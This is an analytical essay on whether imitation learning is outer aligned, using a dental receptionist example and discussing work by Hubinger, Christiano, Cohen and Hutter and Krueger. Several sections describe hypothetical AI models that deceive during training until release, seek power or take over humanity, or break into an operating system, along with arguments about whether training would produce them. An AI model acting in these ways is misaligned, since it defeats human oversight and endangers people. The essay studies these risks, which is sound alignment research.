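# Whether faithful imitation of humans is outer aligned

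## What an imitator is trained to do and what outer alignment asks

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system to act by copying recorded behavior, usually a person's. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, helicopters and robot arms, and it also describes how a language model learns to continue a text. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, are also interested in it because a system that acts only as some human would act ought to be about as safe as that human. To judge whether this is true, we need to state exactly what the training rewards and then test whether it rewards the right thing.

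### The log loss and its optimum

A receptionist at a dental practice answers emails from patients who want to move an appointment. Most of the time she offers the next free slot (action A). Otherwise she asks which days suit the patient (action B). The practice trains a model on her correspondence to answer as she would. She is the *demonstrator*, the person or group whose behavior the system learns to copy. The model is the *imitator*, which chooses its action by predicting hers. Each has a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of events. Here the history is the emails received and sent so far.

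Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set up the problem in nearly the same way and stress that the demonstrator's policy is arbitrary, so the method doesn't assume the receptionist is good at her job. The learner also never sees a score, because her record contains only emails and replies. In reinforcement learning, the main alternative, a system tries actions and receives a reward that depends on how they turn out.

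The simplest way to train the imitator is to treat the task as prediction. The model reads an email, assigns a probability to each possible reply, and receives a penalty that depends on the probability it assigned to the reply she actually sent. Under the *log loss*, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The penalty is zero if the probability was 1, 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if it was one half, and 4.6 nats if it was one in a hundred. Log loss is also commonly called cross-entropy loss, a name given in the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018).

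Fix one history, and write *p*(*a*) for the demonstrator's probability of action *a* and *q*(*a*) for the imitator's. The average penalty, over many emails of that kind, splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_a p(a)\ln q(a) \;=\; -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a) \;+\; \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The first term on the right is the demonstrator's *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable she is. The imitator cannot affect it. The second is the *KL divergence* from demonstrator to imitator, which measures how far *q* lies from *p*. For any positive *x*, ln *x* is at most *x* − 1, with equality only at *x* = 1. Setting *x* = *q*(*a*)/*p*(*a*) and summing over her actions shows that the divergence is never negative, and that it is zero only when *q* equals *p* for every action. So the best possible imitator is unique and has the demonstrator's probabilities.

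The same identity underlies the laws that relate a language model's loss to its size. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), the entropy term is the loss that remains no matter how many parameters or how much data the developer adds. A perfect imitator of an erratic person therefore still has a sizeable loss, and a low loss may only mean that the person was easy to predict.

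Suppose the receptionist picks A 70% of the time. The table compares four imitators, and its last column gives the share of emails on which the imitator's reply would differ from hers if each drew a reply independently.

| Imitator's probability of A | Expected log loss (nats) | KL divergence (nats) | Replies that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0 | 42% |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.082 | 50% |
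| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.778 | 30.4% |
| 1.00 | infinite | infinite | 30% |

An imitator that always offers a slot has infinite log loss, because the receptionist will sooner or later ask a question, an action to which the imitator gave zero probability. Counting mismatches instead would rank the same imitator first. The choice of penalty therefore matters when the demonstrator's actions vary in the same state. Foster and colleagues introduce imitation with a mismatch count, but for demonstrators who always do the same thing in the same state, where both penalties pick out the same policy. People do vary, and for them, of the two penalties, only log loss is minimized by faithful imitation, which means matching all the demonstrator's probabilities, including those of rare actions she would rather not have recorded.

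The result for single replies also holds for whole conversations. The log losses along a conversation add up to the negative logarithm of the conversation's probability, so an imitator that matches her after every history will also produce her conversations as often as she does, as long as the patients respond to it as they did to her. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) treats written text the same way, with the loss falling toward the entropy of the text as the model's predictions approach the true probabilities.

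All of this holds only for situations that the data cover. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) describes behavioral cloning, the plain form of imitation discussed here, as minimizing the divergence "for each state visited by the expert policy". An email of a kind no patient ever sent contributes nothing to the loss, so two imitators that differ only on such emails have the same loss.

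"Her own policy" here means her policy as it appears in the record. Suppose she offers a slot whenever the dentist is running on time and asks a question whenever he is late, but the record leaves out his timekeeping. She never acts at random, but the best imitator offers a slot at random on 70% of days, whether or not the dentist is on time. Adding his timekeeping to the record would remove the problem and reduce the entropy to zero.

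### Outer and inner alignment

Alignment researchers divide the question of whether copying the receptionist is a good idea into two parts, using terms from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on models that themselves search for good actions. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Hubinger said the paper's main distinction is between the loss function developers train a model on and the objective the model learns to follow internally. *Outer alignment* is the match between human goals and the loss function, and *inner alignment* is the match between the loss function and the objective the model learns.

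Training a model to maximize the number of paperclips is an outer failure, because a model that did this perfectly could still be a disaster. An inner failure at the dental practice would be a model that pursues some other aim, answers like the receptionist throughout training, and departs from her once the practice starts using it. Hubinger always classes this kind of deception as an inner problem, because a deceptive model has to depart from the best answer on some input and so does not have the best possible loss. Showing that imitation is outer aligned would therefore not show that any particular imitator is safe.

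Alex Turner objects to dividing alignment into inner and outer problems. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) criticizes a plan in which developers capture what they want in a loss function, train on it, and get the AI to care about that objective and nothing else. Turner argues that every step involves an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. Imitation avoids part of this criticism, since nobody has to write down what they want and the log loss measures only the distance from a person. A perfect imitator need not care about the loss either, because the receptionist it copies has no interest in prediction error.

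That last point exposes an ambiguity in how people state the outer alignment question. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asks whether we would like a model that was "trying to optimize for the given loss". For imitation, such a model differs from one that performs optimally on the loss. A model that aimed for low prediction error for its own sake, and whose outputs affected what it had to predict, could lower its error by making the world more predictable. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* raises this worry about models whose forecasts help shape the future they are forecasting. The model that performs optimally on the log loss is the copied receptionist, which has no such motive. This report therefore uses the more careful version of Hubinger's test, which concerns how well a model performs on the loss rather than what it is trying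 to do.

### Outer aligned at optimum

On Hubinger's definition, a loss function is *outer aligned at optimum* if every possible model that minimizes it is at least trying to do what we want. Possible models include every function from inputs to outputs. The test is demanding for most training objectives, because many different models may tie for best and nobody can describe them all. Imitation has an advantage because its optimum is a single policy, that of a person we can meet.

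Hubinger gives two reasons to care whether a loss function's optimum is aligned, even though no real training run reaches it. The first is that loss functions outlast the systems trained on them, so a good one benefits from each improvement in architecture. The second is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimize hard for it. A loss function that gives acceptable models at today's level of ability may give bad ones when developers push further. Knowing that the optimum is good nearly rules out two ways this can happen: the measure could diverge from the goal at extreme values, or it could be merely correlated with the goal, so that training improves the measure without advancing the goal. Hubinger concedes that other failures can still occur before the optimum is reached, including models that pursue a proxy and models that deceive.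 I would read the argument only as a reason to prefer some training objectives over others, because it puts no bound on how badly a nearly optimal model may behave.

Readers asked why the definition needs the word "trying". One wrote that a literally optimal model would surely just do what we want, without even innocent failures. Hubinger replied that he is content with a model that tries, because the best possible imitator of humans still makes human mistakes and he wants to count it as aligned. If the receptionist misreads one date in two hundred, her perfect copy does too, so without "trying" no imitation objective could meet the definition. But with "trying", a model can make large mistakes and still meet it. A commenter on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger's later attempt to tidy up these definitions, gives the example of a well-meaning AI researcher who is trying to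 do what we want but unwittingly builds a dangerous system.

Another objection, if it held, would mean that no loss function is aligned. For any optimal model, there could be a second one that gives the same output for every input but first breaks into the computer's operating system. Both have the same loss, so a harmful model is among the optimal ones. Hubinger answered that he counts every possible channel between the model and the world as input or output, which makes the break-in part of the second model's output. This answer preserves the definition but creates a problem for imitation. The receptionist's record contains what she typed, but nothing about how a program should use memory or a network connection. A log loss on her replies therefore doesn't constrain how the model uses those channels, so something other than imitation has to.

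The tie between imitators that differ only on unseen emails causes a similar problem, because a model could memorize the right answers to a finite set of examples, do anything elsewhere, and still score perfectly. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* therefore places the optimum "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", which Hubinger explains as the best possible loss on every data point the model ever encounters, including after deployment. One reader asked which distribution the infinite data should come from. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* works out a fair reply for the case of a person who answers in a controlled setting. The right answer to a new input is whatever that person would have done with it, even if nobody asks her.

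Given the opening "Hi I'm Lukas and…", a language model trained on internet text has to infer who is likely to be writing and what sort of page this is. It does not predict what some fixed person would do on discovering that they had just typed those words. To define perfect prediction here, we have to imagine a much larger internet from which the real one is a sample, and the choice of that imaginary internet affects whether faithful imitation counts as outer aligned.

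Hubinger has argued that some schemes built on pure prediction fail his test for a related reason. Ideal prediction from finite data considers every program that could have produced the data, and some of those programs might contain agents that predict well for a time in order to gain influence later. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* objects that imitating a human consists of predicting what the human will do and then doing it, so an argument against prediction is also an argument against imitation. It also argues that Hubinger's argument fails, because a model that gives the best answer on every input it meets cannot give a worse one to gain influence, so such agents are a problem of inner alignment. That seems right given the meaning of "optimal" just described, but it helps little in practice, because good behavior on the training data doesn't distinguish such an agent from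 an honest predictor.

At the optimum, the model is a perfect copy of the receptionist, with her aims and scruples, so it tries to do what she wants. Outer alignment requires it to try to do what *we* want, where "we" includes the practice, its patients and anyone else the system affects. The objective therefore passes only if the demonstrator, placed in the copy's position, would try to do what we want. She might instead put her friends at the front of the queue, or be scrupulous at her desk but behave differently with ten thousand inboxes to run. Hubinger accepts that the alignment of HCH, an idealized tree of humans who consult one another, likely depends heavily on which humans are in it and what policy they follow. A demonstrator who agreed to answer only arithmetic questions would pass easily, so a verdict also means little unless we specify how capable the copy must be.

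### Where present language models stand

Imitation was common in machine learning well before chatbots. Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that object recognizers copied human labelers and translation systems copied human translators, and he named reinforcement learning as the most prominent exception. Developers now use both imitation and reinforcement learning to train language models. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, under the log loss. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a smaller set of example answers, and reinforcement learning follows.

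In pretraining, a model does not imitate any one person. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a model that first learns to simulate many different characters, after which further training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Those characters include villains, as Anthropic's *Assistant axis* acknowledges. When Anthropic looked for the source of harmful behavior that its Claude 4 models had shown in tests, it considered whether its own rewards had accidentally encouraged the behavior. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* attributes the behavior mostly to the pretrained model and says that later training failed to discourage it. Although this is a company's account of its own product, it is evidence against the assumption that the imitative stage is safe and that problems begin with the rewards. It is much weaker evidence against copying one well-chosen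 person, whose record would be very different from the internet.

People also write a smaller share of the text that models imitate than they used to. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people were once the only source of answers good enough to train on, but that this changed as models improved. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Claude now ranks possible responses and writes some of the training data for its successors, which means that a successor trained to imitate that data is imitating an earlier model.

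Reinforcement learning then moves the system away from its demonstrators. Suppose the dental practice rewards its model for every appointment moved within the hour, and offering a slot achieves this slightly more often than asking a question. The best policy under that reward offers a slot every time, but its log loss is infinite. In practice, developers mix the two methods, and *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights* acknowledges that the line between them is blurrier than it once seemed. A developer can sample many answers from a model, keep the ones that earn the highest reward, and train on those with the log loss. The model is then trained with an imitator's loss, but it learns to copy a model's behavior filtered by a reward.

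## The argument that a copy of a human is safe by construction

If the best possible imitator of the receptionist is a copy of her, then a practice that trusts her should be able to trust it. Paul Christiano set out this idea in *Against mimicry*, one of his essays on AI control hosted by Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. A "copycat" is his term for an agent that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its main advantage for safety is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". The user can be confident that it won't scheme to take over the world, unless the user would do so in its place. Christiano thinks this rules out most of the possible catastrophes, and for a reason that is easy to understand.

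The receptionist isn't a computer program, so it may be unclear what acting "in its place" means. Christiano suggests imagining that the user operates the machine by remote control. She still pursues her own interests, but her outputs have exactly the same format as the machine's. At the dental practice, the receptionist would type into the box that the program normally fills. She may have information that the program lacks, such as that a patient has just lost his job, and the program then has to predict her reply from the information it has.

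A machine that imitates a person is only as safe as that person would be in the same position. Christiano himself eventually rejects the argument, though for a different reason, because a machine that cannot match a person exactly may come closest by copying only the person's failures.

### What no human has ever done

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a narrower claim at length. They ask whether an advanced system that learns to imitate people would take power over everyone, leaving nobody able to resist, and then kill off humanity or let it die out. Their preprint was circulating by April 2024, and *AI Magazine* published the paper in November 2025.

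Cohen and Hutter think an imitator is very unlikely to take control of humanity and then let everyone die. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans who had it would accept extinction. An imitator that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitator will probably imitate well, so it will probably do neither. Because training pushes the system toward being indistinguishable from a human, Cohen and Hutter also think the burden of proof is on anyone who predicts a catastrophe to make every step of the story plausible.

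"Easy to tell apart" is a claim about what training produces, not about whether somebody would notice in time. A tendency to seize power would make the system's predictions of human behavior worse, so a learner that keeps improving its predictions should lose the tendency. This works only if the tendency affects predictions on data the learner sees.

The conclusion is also much weaker than outer alignment. A system could steal from its owners, lie to patients or help one faction rig an election without coming close to causing human extinction. Some people do these things, and a faithful imitator of such a person would do them too.

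When Grilo (2024) reposted *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett replied that he agreed with the thesis but found the argument weak. He wrote that no human has ever controlled all of humanity because no human has ever been able to. He argued that history is therefore no evidence of what people would do if they could, and that it is easy to imagine some of them choosing to rule everyone else.

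Grilo answered that few people want that much. Someone who receives $10 million has little reason to take risks to reach $10 trillion, and a good imitator would be no more inclined to take them. He added that people usually acquire power gradually, and that many imitators would exist at once, so no single one is likely to get far ahead of the rest. Barnett thought such ambition was more common, and would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would want the $10 trillion without broad consent, if they could get it and spend it.

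Barnett's objection seems right about control. A perfect imitator does what its demonstrator *would* do in each situation, and "no human has ever done this" covers only the situations that people have been in. The objection is much weaker against the claim about extinction, since even a tyrant usually wants people to rule over. Barnett is fairly confident that the vast majority of people would not want to cause human extinction, though he stresses that this is a guess about circumstances nobody has experienced.

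Barnett thinks imitators are safe because they won't have godlike powers. He doesn't consider relying on this a sound long-term strategy, because almost any AI system is safe if it is weak enough. This limit on their powers is also less reassuring for a copy that runs much faster than a person, since there is no record of humans acting at that speed.

### A learner that asks when it is unsure

The argument so far assumes that an advanced imitator will imitate well. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) had already tried to prove something similar in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They design an imitator and prove an upper limit on the probability of an event when the imitator acts, provided the event would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted throughout.

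This needs a proof because an imitator's actions change what it sees next. One odd reply to a patient can start a correspondence unlike any in the receptionist's record. The imitator's predictions may be worse there, and its next reply may be odder still. Earlier theoretical work dealt with this by assuming the world restarts, as when a driving agent gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues point out that a sales representative cannot restart a relationship with a real client. Their imitator therefore learns while it acts, with no separate training phase, and it can hand any decision back to the demonstrator.

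It begins with a list of models of the demonstrator, each of them a complete policy, and a *prior weight* for each, which expresses how plausible the model is before any evidence comes in. The list may be infinite, provided that its members can be numbered. It could, for example, contain every computer program that computes a policy in linear time, with more weight on shorter programs. At each step the imitator then does four things:

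1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to what the demonstrator did. The resulting *posterior* weights depend only on actions that the demonstrator chose, so the imitator doesn't treat its own output as evidence about her.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a top set. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The designers choose α, and a smaller α lets in more models.
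3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that action. It takes the action with that probability.
4. Unless the models agree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose that three models of the receptionist are in the top set.

| | Offers a slot | Asks which days suit |
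|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Model 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Lowest probability | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The imitator offers a slot by itself with probability 0.60, asks the patient a question with probability 0.25, and passes the email to the receptionist with probability 0.15. If Model 1 is the true one, the patient gets a slot with probability 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.705, close to the 0.70 he would have if the receptionist answered everything herself.

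The caution matters most for rare actions. The imitator takes an action on its own only if every model in the top set gives some probability to her taking it. If even one model gives zero probability to her canceling a whole day's appointments, the imitator will never do that on its own.

Developers don't usually train imitators this way. A neural network trained on the log loss produces one set of probabilities and acts on them, without keeping a collection of competing models or stopping to ask a human. The results below therefore don't apply to current language models.

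Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a travel agent who serves three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, she tells her coworkers whether it should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties and photogenic food. For each client and each feature, she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. These twelve unknown probabilities, with three possible values each, give the imitator 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of her. A client quits once the recommendations make some other set of tastes more than 100 times as likely as the client's real tastes, so a client who always wants a Michelin star quits the first time a recommended restaurant lacks one.

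Each run of the simulation lasted 32,768 steps, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Across 20 runs with different random seeds, the imitator asked the agent for help an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, and no client quit. On most steps no client makes a request, and every model predicts that the agent will do nothing. Clients make about 12,300 requests in a run of this length, so the agent had to handle about 4% of them. With only 20 runs, however, this result is compatible with a chance of up to about 14% per run that some client quits.

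One run also shows how cautious the imitator is. After 1,000 steps, the models in the top set gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 for one combination of the second client's features. The model with the most weight gave 0.22, but the imitator used the lowest probability, 0.11.

### What the theorems guarantee

The argument depends on the true model of the demonstrator staying in the top set, because this ensures that the lowest probability any model in the set gives an action is no higher than her real probability of taking it. By Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues, the true model never drops out with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is its prior weight. If the imitator of the travel agent starts with equal weight on all 531,441 models, the chance of ever dropping the true one is at most 5.3 in a billion.

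Theorem 1 limits how often the imitator asks. Without such a limit the other results would be trivial, since an imitator that always asks is just the demonstrator. Take the probability of asking at each step, cube it, and add up the cubes over an infinite future. The expected total is at most

$$s=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where |*A*| is the number of available actions. A finite total still allows the imitator to go on asking forever, but less and less often. If it asked with probability 1/√*t* at step *t*, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, even though it would ask about 200 times in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 times in the first million.

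These results support safety by limiting how much more likely the imitator is than the demonstrator to take any given action. While the true model is in the top set, the imitator takes an action on its own with at most the demonstrator's probability. It can also ask her to choose, which leads to the action with probability θ times her probability of choosing it, where θ is the probability of asking. The total is at most (1 + θ) times her probability, and this factor falls toward 1 as the imitator asks less. For a whole history of actions, the factors for all the steps multiply.

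Theorem 5 turns this into a bound on bad events. Let *B* be any event in the first *t* steps, let *E* be the event that the true model never leaves the top set, and write *P*<sub>dem</sub> and *P*<sub>im</sub> for probabilities when the demonstrator or the imitator is in charge. Then

$$P_{\text{im}}(B\cap E)\;\le\;\frac{t^{2}s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^{2}s}{27\,P_{\text{dem}}(B)}\;-\;3\ln\ln\!\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,P_{\text{dem}}(B)^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}$$

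The right-hand side shrinks toward zero as *P*<sub>dem</sub>(*B*) does, so the less likely the demonstrator is to cause an event, the less likely the imitator is to cause it while *E* holds. But the bound falls extremely slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability. For very rare events, squaring that probability, say from one in a trillion to one in a trillion trillion, lowers the bound only by a factor of about eight. Cohen and colleagues say they couldn't prove a tighter bound because Theorem 1 limits only how much the imitator asks on average, and a rare event might happen mainly in the unusual runs where it goes on asking for much longer.

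The travel agency shows how weak the bound is. There are 17 possible actions, the 16 combinations of features and doing nothing. With equal prior weights and α = 10⁻¹⁴, *s* is about 2.2 × 10⁵⁰ and *t*²*s* about 2.3 × 10⁵⁹. A bound of 1 or more is useless, since no probability exceeds 1. To get below 1, the expression inside the large brackets has to exceed the cube root of *t*²*s*, about 6 × 10¹⁹. That requires an event whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about

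$$e^{-6\times 10^{19}}$$

No event that can happen in the simulation is that rare. The least likely outcome at any step is that one of the less frequent clients asks and receives the agent's least likely combination. The probability of that outcome is at least 1/16 × 1/81. Even if it happened at all 32,768 steps, the probability of the whole history would be about *e*<sup>−235,000</sup>. Setting α less cautiously, at one hundredth of *w*, accepts a 1% chance of losing the true model and still leaves the bound with an exponent of about −3 × 10¹³.

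So for anything the travel agent might do, Theorem 5 gives the direction of the guarantee but no usable number. Theorem 1 gives no usable number here either, because the sum of the cubes over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway. The simulation produced few requests for help and no lost clients, but the theorems don't predict these results.

The guarantee is strong for actions the demonstrator would never take. If she always picks a Michelin star for a particular client, the true model gives probability zero to leaving it out. While that model is in the top set, the imitator never leaves the star out when it acts alone, and when it asks her, she doesn't either. By Theorem 2, the chance that the star is ever left out is at most 5.3 in a billion. Outside toy examples, though, few models of a person give any action a probability of exactly zero.

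Cohen and colleagues had a good reason to focus on rare events. Earlier results assume a limit on how bad an outcome can be, and under that assumption a small increase in the chance of a disaster hardly matters. Cohen and colleagues argue that people already keep the chance of truly devastating events below 1%, so an increase from one in a billion to 1% should worry us far more than one from 1% to 2%. If a person would never do something, there may be an arbitrarily good reason for not doing it.

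A related theorem by Cohen and colleagues bounds the KL divergence from imitator to demonstrator between the two courses of events, again assuming that the true model stays in the top set. This divergence is infinite when the imitator does something that the demonstrator never would. The log loss uses the opposite order and is infinite when the imitator rules out something that she sometimes does. The theorem's order suits a safety argument because it tolerates an imitator that leaves out some of what she does and penalizes one that adds to it.

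The most demanding condition for all of this is *realizability*, the assumption that the true demonstrator is one of the models on the imitator's list. It holds for the travel agent because the simulation's designers built her from the same twelve probabilities. A real receptionist gets tired, remembers old quarrels and changes her mind, and no list of programs that anyone could search is likely to contain an exact model of her. Cohen and colleagues concede that the assumption is often infeasible. They think it plausible that a good approximation would be enough if it also gave the bad events a low probability, but they don't prove it.

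The designers must also set α a few orders of magnitude below *w*. Since they don't know which model is true, they have to estimate *w*, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to do so. A more cautious α, ten times smaller, cuts the upper bound on the chance of losing the true model by a factor of ten but makes *s* a thousand times larger. Letting the demonstrator act alone for a while at the start can help, if her actions quickly rule out many of the wrong models.

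Theorem 5 and the divergence bound also require the environment to respond to an action in the same way whoever takes it. Patients must respond to the same email in the same way whether the receptionist or the program wrote it. The receptionist must also behave the same regardless of which past replies were hers, and a real receptionist might not. If the program handles all the routine emails and leaves her only the awkward ones, she may become impatient, or start assuming that the program has already checked the diary.

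Even when these conditions hold, the theorems only compare the imitator with the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is likely to do something terrible, the theorems place no useful limit on the chance that the imitator does it too. They mainly address whether a learner will end up close to its demonstrator, which is a matter of inner alignment. Cohen and his coauthors announced the work under the title *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* and presented it as a limit on what *mesa-optimizers* could accomplish. A mesa-optimizer is a learned model, or part of one, that searches for ways to achieve some goal.

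### Whether training would produce a copy

Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments that an advanced imitator would cause human extinction. They restate all six in their own words, and note that Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct and that Gwern Branwen considers his scenario only plausible enough to discuss. Most of the six describe training that was supposed to produce a copy of a human but produced something else.

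David Krueger argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that a flexible learner that prefers simple explanations should learn something like a planning process when it imitates humans, because human decisions come partly from planning. But it probably won't learn exactly the right process, and a planner that is slightly wrong might have goals that people don't share and seek power to achieve them. For example, if a person plans only a limited time ahead, or cares about a result only up to a point, the learner might pick up the planning and miss the limit. A copy of a receptionist who tries to fill the gaps in this week's diary might then try to fill every gap in every future week, and take steps to stop anyone from interfering.

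Krueger also gives three reasons why this may not matter. The person may rely on context that the learner lacks, in which case what the learner picks up could look quite different. Mistakes in the copy may be fairly harmless. Developers could also restrict the kinds of model that training can produce, to exclude planners. He says he is very uncertain how serious the problem is.

Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument puts more weight on simplicity. "Achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a human would". So the learner might model some of the human actions it sees as optimal, and then do what is actually optimal in similar situations, which could include taking control of humanity to ensure success.

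Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to account for all of its data. A model in which people always act like people is simpler than one in which they act like perfect optimizers in a few situations. Developers also couldn't collect only optimal actions, because humans generally can't recognize which actions are optimal. And if optimal planning includes taking over the world just to be sure, no human has ever planned optimally. Even someone who agonizes over the wording of a paper for hours is easy to distinguish from such a planner. Cohen and Hutter think the objection relies on two different meanings of competence, ordinary good work when the learner studies people and world conquest when it acts.

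One objection is that real learning is messy, so a system could settle on a wrong explanation simply because it is close to the right one. Proponents reply that training scores each explanation by how well it fits the data, so if a better explanation is only a small change away, an advanced algorithm will probably make that change.

This convincingly answers the idea that a world-conquering planner could survive training on human behavior, but it is less convincing against Krueger's original example. A planner with the wrong time limit might predict every email in the receptionist's record perfectly and differ from her only when it gets an opportunity she never had, so log loss could not distinguish it from a faithful imitator. A defender of Krueger could also say that a neural network may learn planning in general before it learns the human limits on it, so stopping training too early would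 produce a dangerous model. But in both cases the system isn't a faithful imitator, so neither case shows that a perfect copy would be unsafe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made two other arguments. In 2008 he suggested that good prediction requires some part of the system to decide what to think about, and that this part, aiming at accuracy, might seize the world's resources to improve it. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part has no evidence that its choices affect anything beyond the computation it belongs to. A simpler model, in which the effects of those choices end when the prediction is output, explains its experience equally well. In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan, and that this planning ability might then find that controlling people is the best plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that a simulated planner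 produces a plan inside the simulation, and the argument does not show that the system would carry it out in the real world.

Christiano's 2016 argument is close to Hubinger's worry about hidden agents that predict well until they can gain influence. Cohen and Hutter think a predictor would favor a simpler explanation that generates the same data without such agents.

Cohen and Hutter attribute to Hubinger and colleagues an argument about deception, in which a model imitates humans during training only to protect its own goals until release. They point out that the original 2019 paper illustrates this with reinforcement learning, and they argue that an imitator has little reason to form the necessary beliefs about training and release. This reply looks weaker for language models than for imitators in general, because a language model's training text describes how developers train and release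 such models. Cohen and Hutter also argue that during training the deceptive part of the model does nothing except approve the human-like answer. A fixed "yes" would do that equally well, so training should gradually remove the deceptive part. They hold this view less firmly because it depends on the network's design.

In Branwen's scenario, from a 2022 short story, a system that imitates human text infers that its own recent output belongs to the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and it continues the story to the end, including the extinction of humanity. The imitation might be faithful throughout, because people do write such stories. Cohen and Hutter reply that this is unlikely unless someone sets it up deliberately, and that a human author can describe a takeover without knowing how to carry one out. A faithful copy of the author would therefore write a story that wouldn't work as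 a plan. Like Barnett's reason for optimism, this argument relies on the limits of human ability, and it leaves open what such a system would do with the harmful plans that people do know how to write.

Cohen and Hutter conclude that regulators can safely treat imitators differently from agents that plan over the long term, and should avoid burdening imitators with restrictions meant for those agents. Few of today's leading systems would benefit from this distinction. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement-learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive base model.

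## What the objective prefers when exact imitation is impossible

Only an exact copy is guaranteed never to do anything its user wouldn't do. Real imitators have too little data, too small a network or the wrong kind of body, so training has to select among inexact copies using a measure of how close each one comes to the demonstrator. The choice of measure hardly matters when an exact copy is available, since every divergence discussed below is zero for the exact copy and positive for anything else. Otherwise, different measures can select very different machines, so whoever picks the measure partly decides what the system will do, as someone who writes a reward does.

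### A robot that can match only the failures

In his essay on Arbital, Christiano objects to copying using the example of a robot that learns to stack blocks. The person demonstrating the task stacks the blocks in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does.

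The person stacks the blocks fast with probability 0.95 and never stacks them slowly, and the stack collapses with probability 0.05. The KL divergence from robot to human averages ln(*q*/*p*) over what the robot does, where *q* is the robot's probability and *p* the person's. It is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats, if the robot always fails, and infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. Always failing is therefore the best available imitation, although anyone who wanted the blocks stacked would have the robot stack them slowly.

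The log loss corresponds to the opposite direction, from human to robot, and is infinite for every robot here because none can stack fast. To compare them, we can suppose that a fluke produces a fast stack once in a million trials, whatever the robot's policy. The person's fast stacks add 0.95 × ln(1,000,000), or 13.1 nats, to every robot's loss. Training can reduce only the other term, 0.05 × ln(1/*q*(collapse)), which is smallest when the robot fails as often as possible. In the table, only the log loss column includes the fluke.

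| Robot | KL, robot to human (nats) | Log loss (nats) | Chance of same outcome as the person | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 3.0 | 13.12 | 5% | 97.5% |
| Stacks slowly 95%, fails 5% | infinite | 13.27 | 0.25% | 97.5% |
| Always stacks slowly | infinite | infinite | 0% | 100% |

The last column concerns a judge who sees one trial and guesses whether the person or the robot produced it. Christiano lists difficulty of detection among the measures that favor a robot that always fails, but on this version of the measure, that robot only ties with the useful one.

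Here, both directions of the KL divergence select the person's behavior on the occasions when she does something the robot can do. If she had stacked slowly once in a thousand trials, the best imitator would stack slowly with probability 0.001/0.051, about 2%, and fail the rest of the time.

A defender of imitation can reply that the objective is fine, because a good approximation of ideal prediction will learn everything the person does that it is able to learn, and errors come only from too few samples or a poor approximation. On this view, wanting the robot to just get the blocks stacked means wanting a different kind of AI, which would need its own safety argument. That point is fair, since "stack them somehow" is a goal, and imitation was meant to avoid giving machines goals. But the rest of the reply doesn't answer the example, because a robot could predict the person perfectly and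 still have a slow arm. More data would only confirm that she never stacks slowly.

Christiano's remote-control test gives a better answer. A person who operates the robot is also limited by its slow arm, so her record shows her stacking the blocks slowly, and a faithful copy stacks them too. The test removes the difference in bodies, but if she does calculations in her head that the network cannot do, her record still contains answers that the network cannot reproduce.

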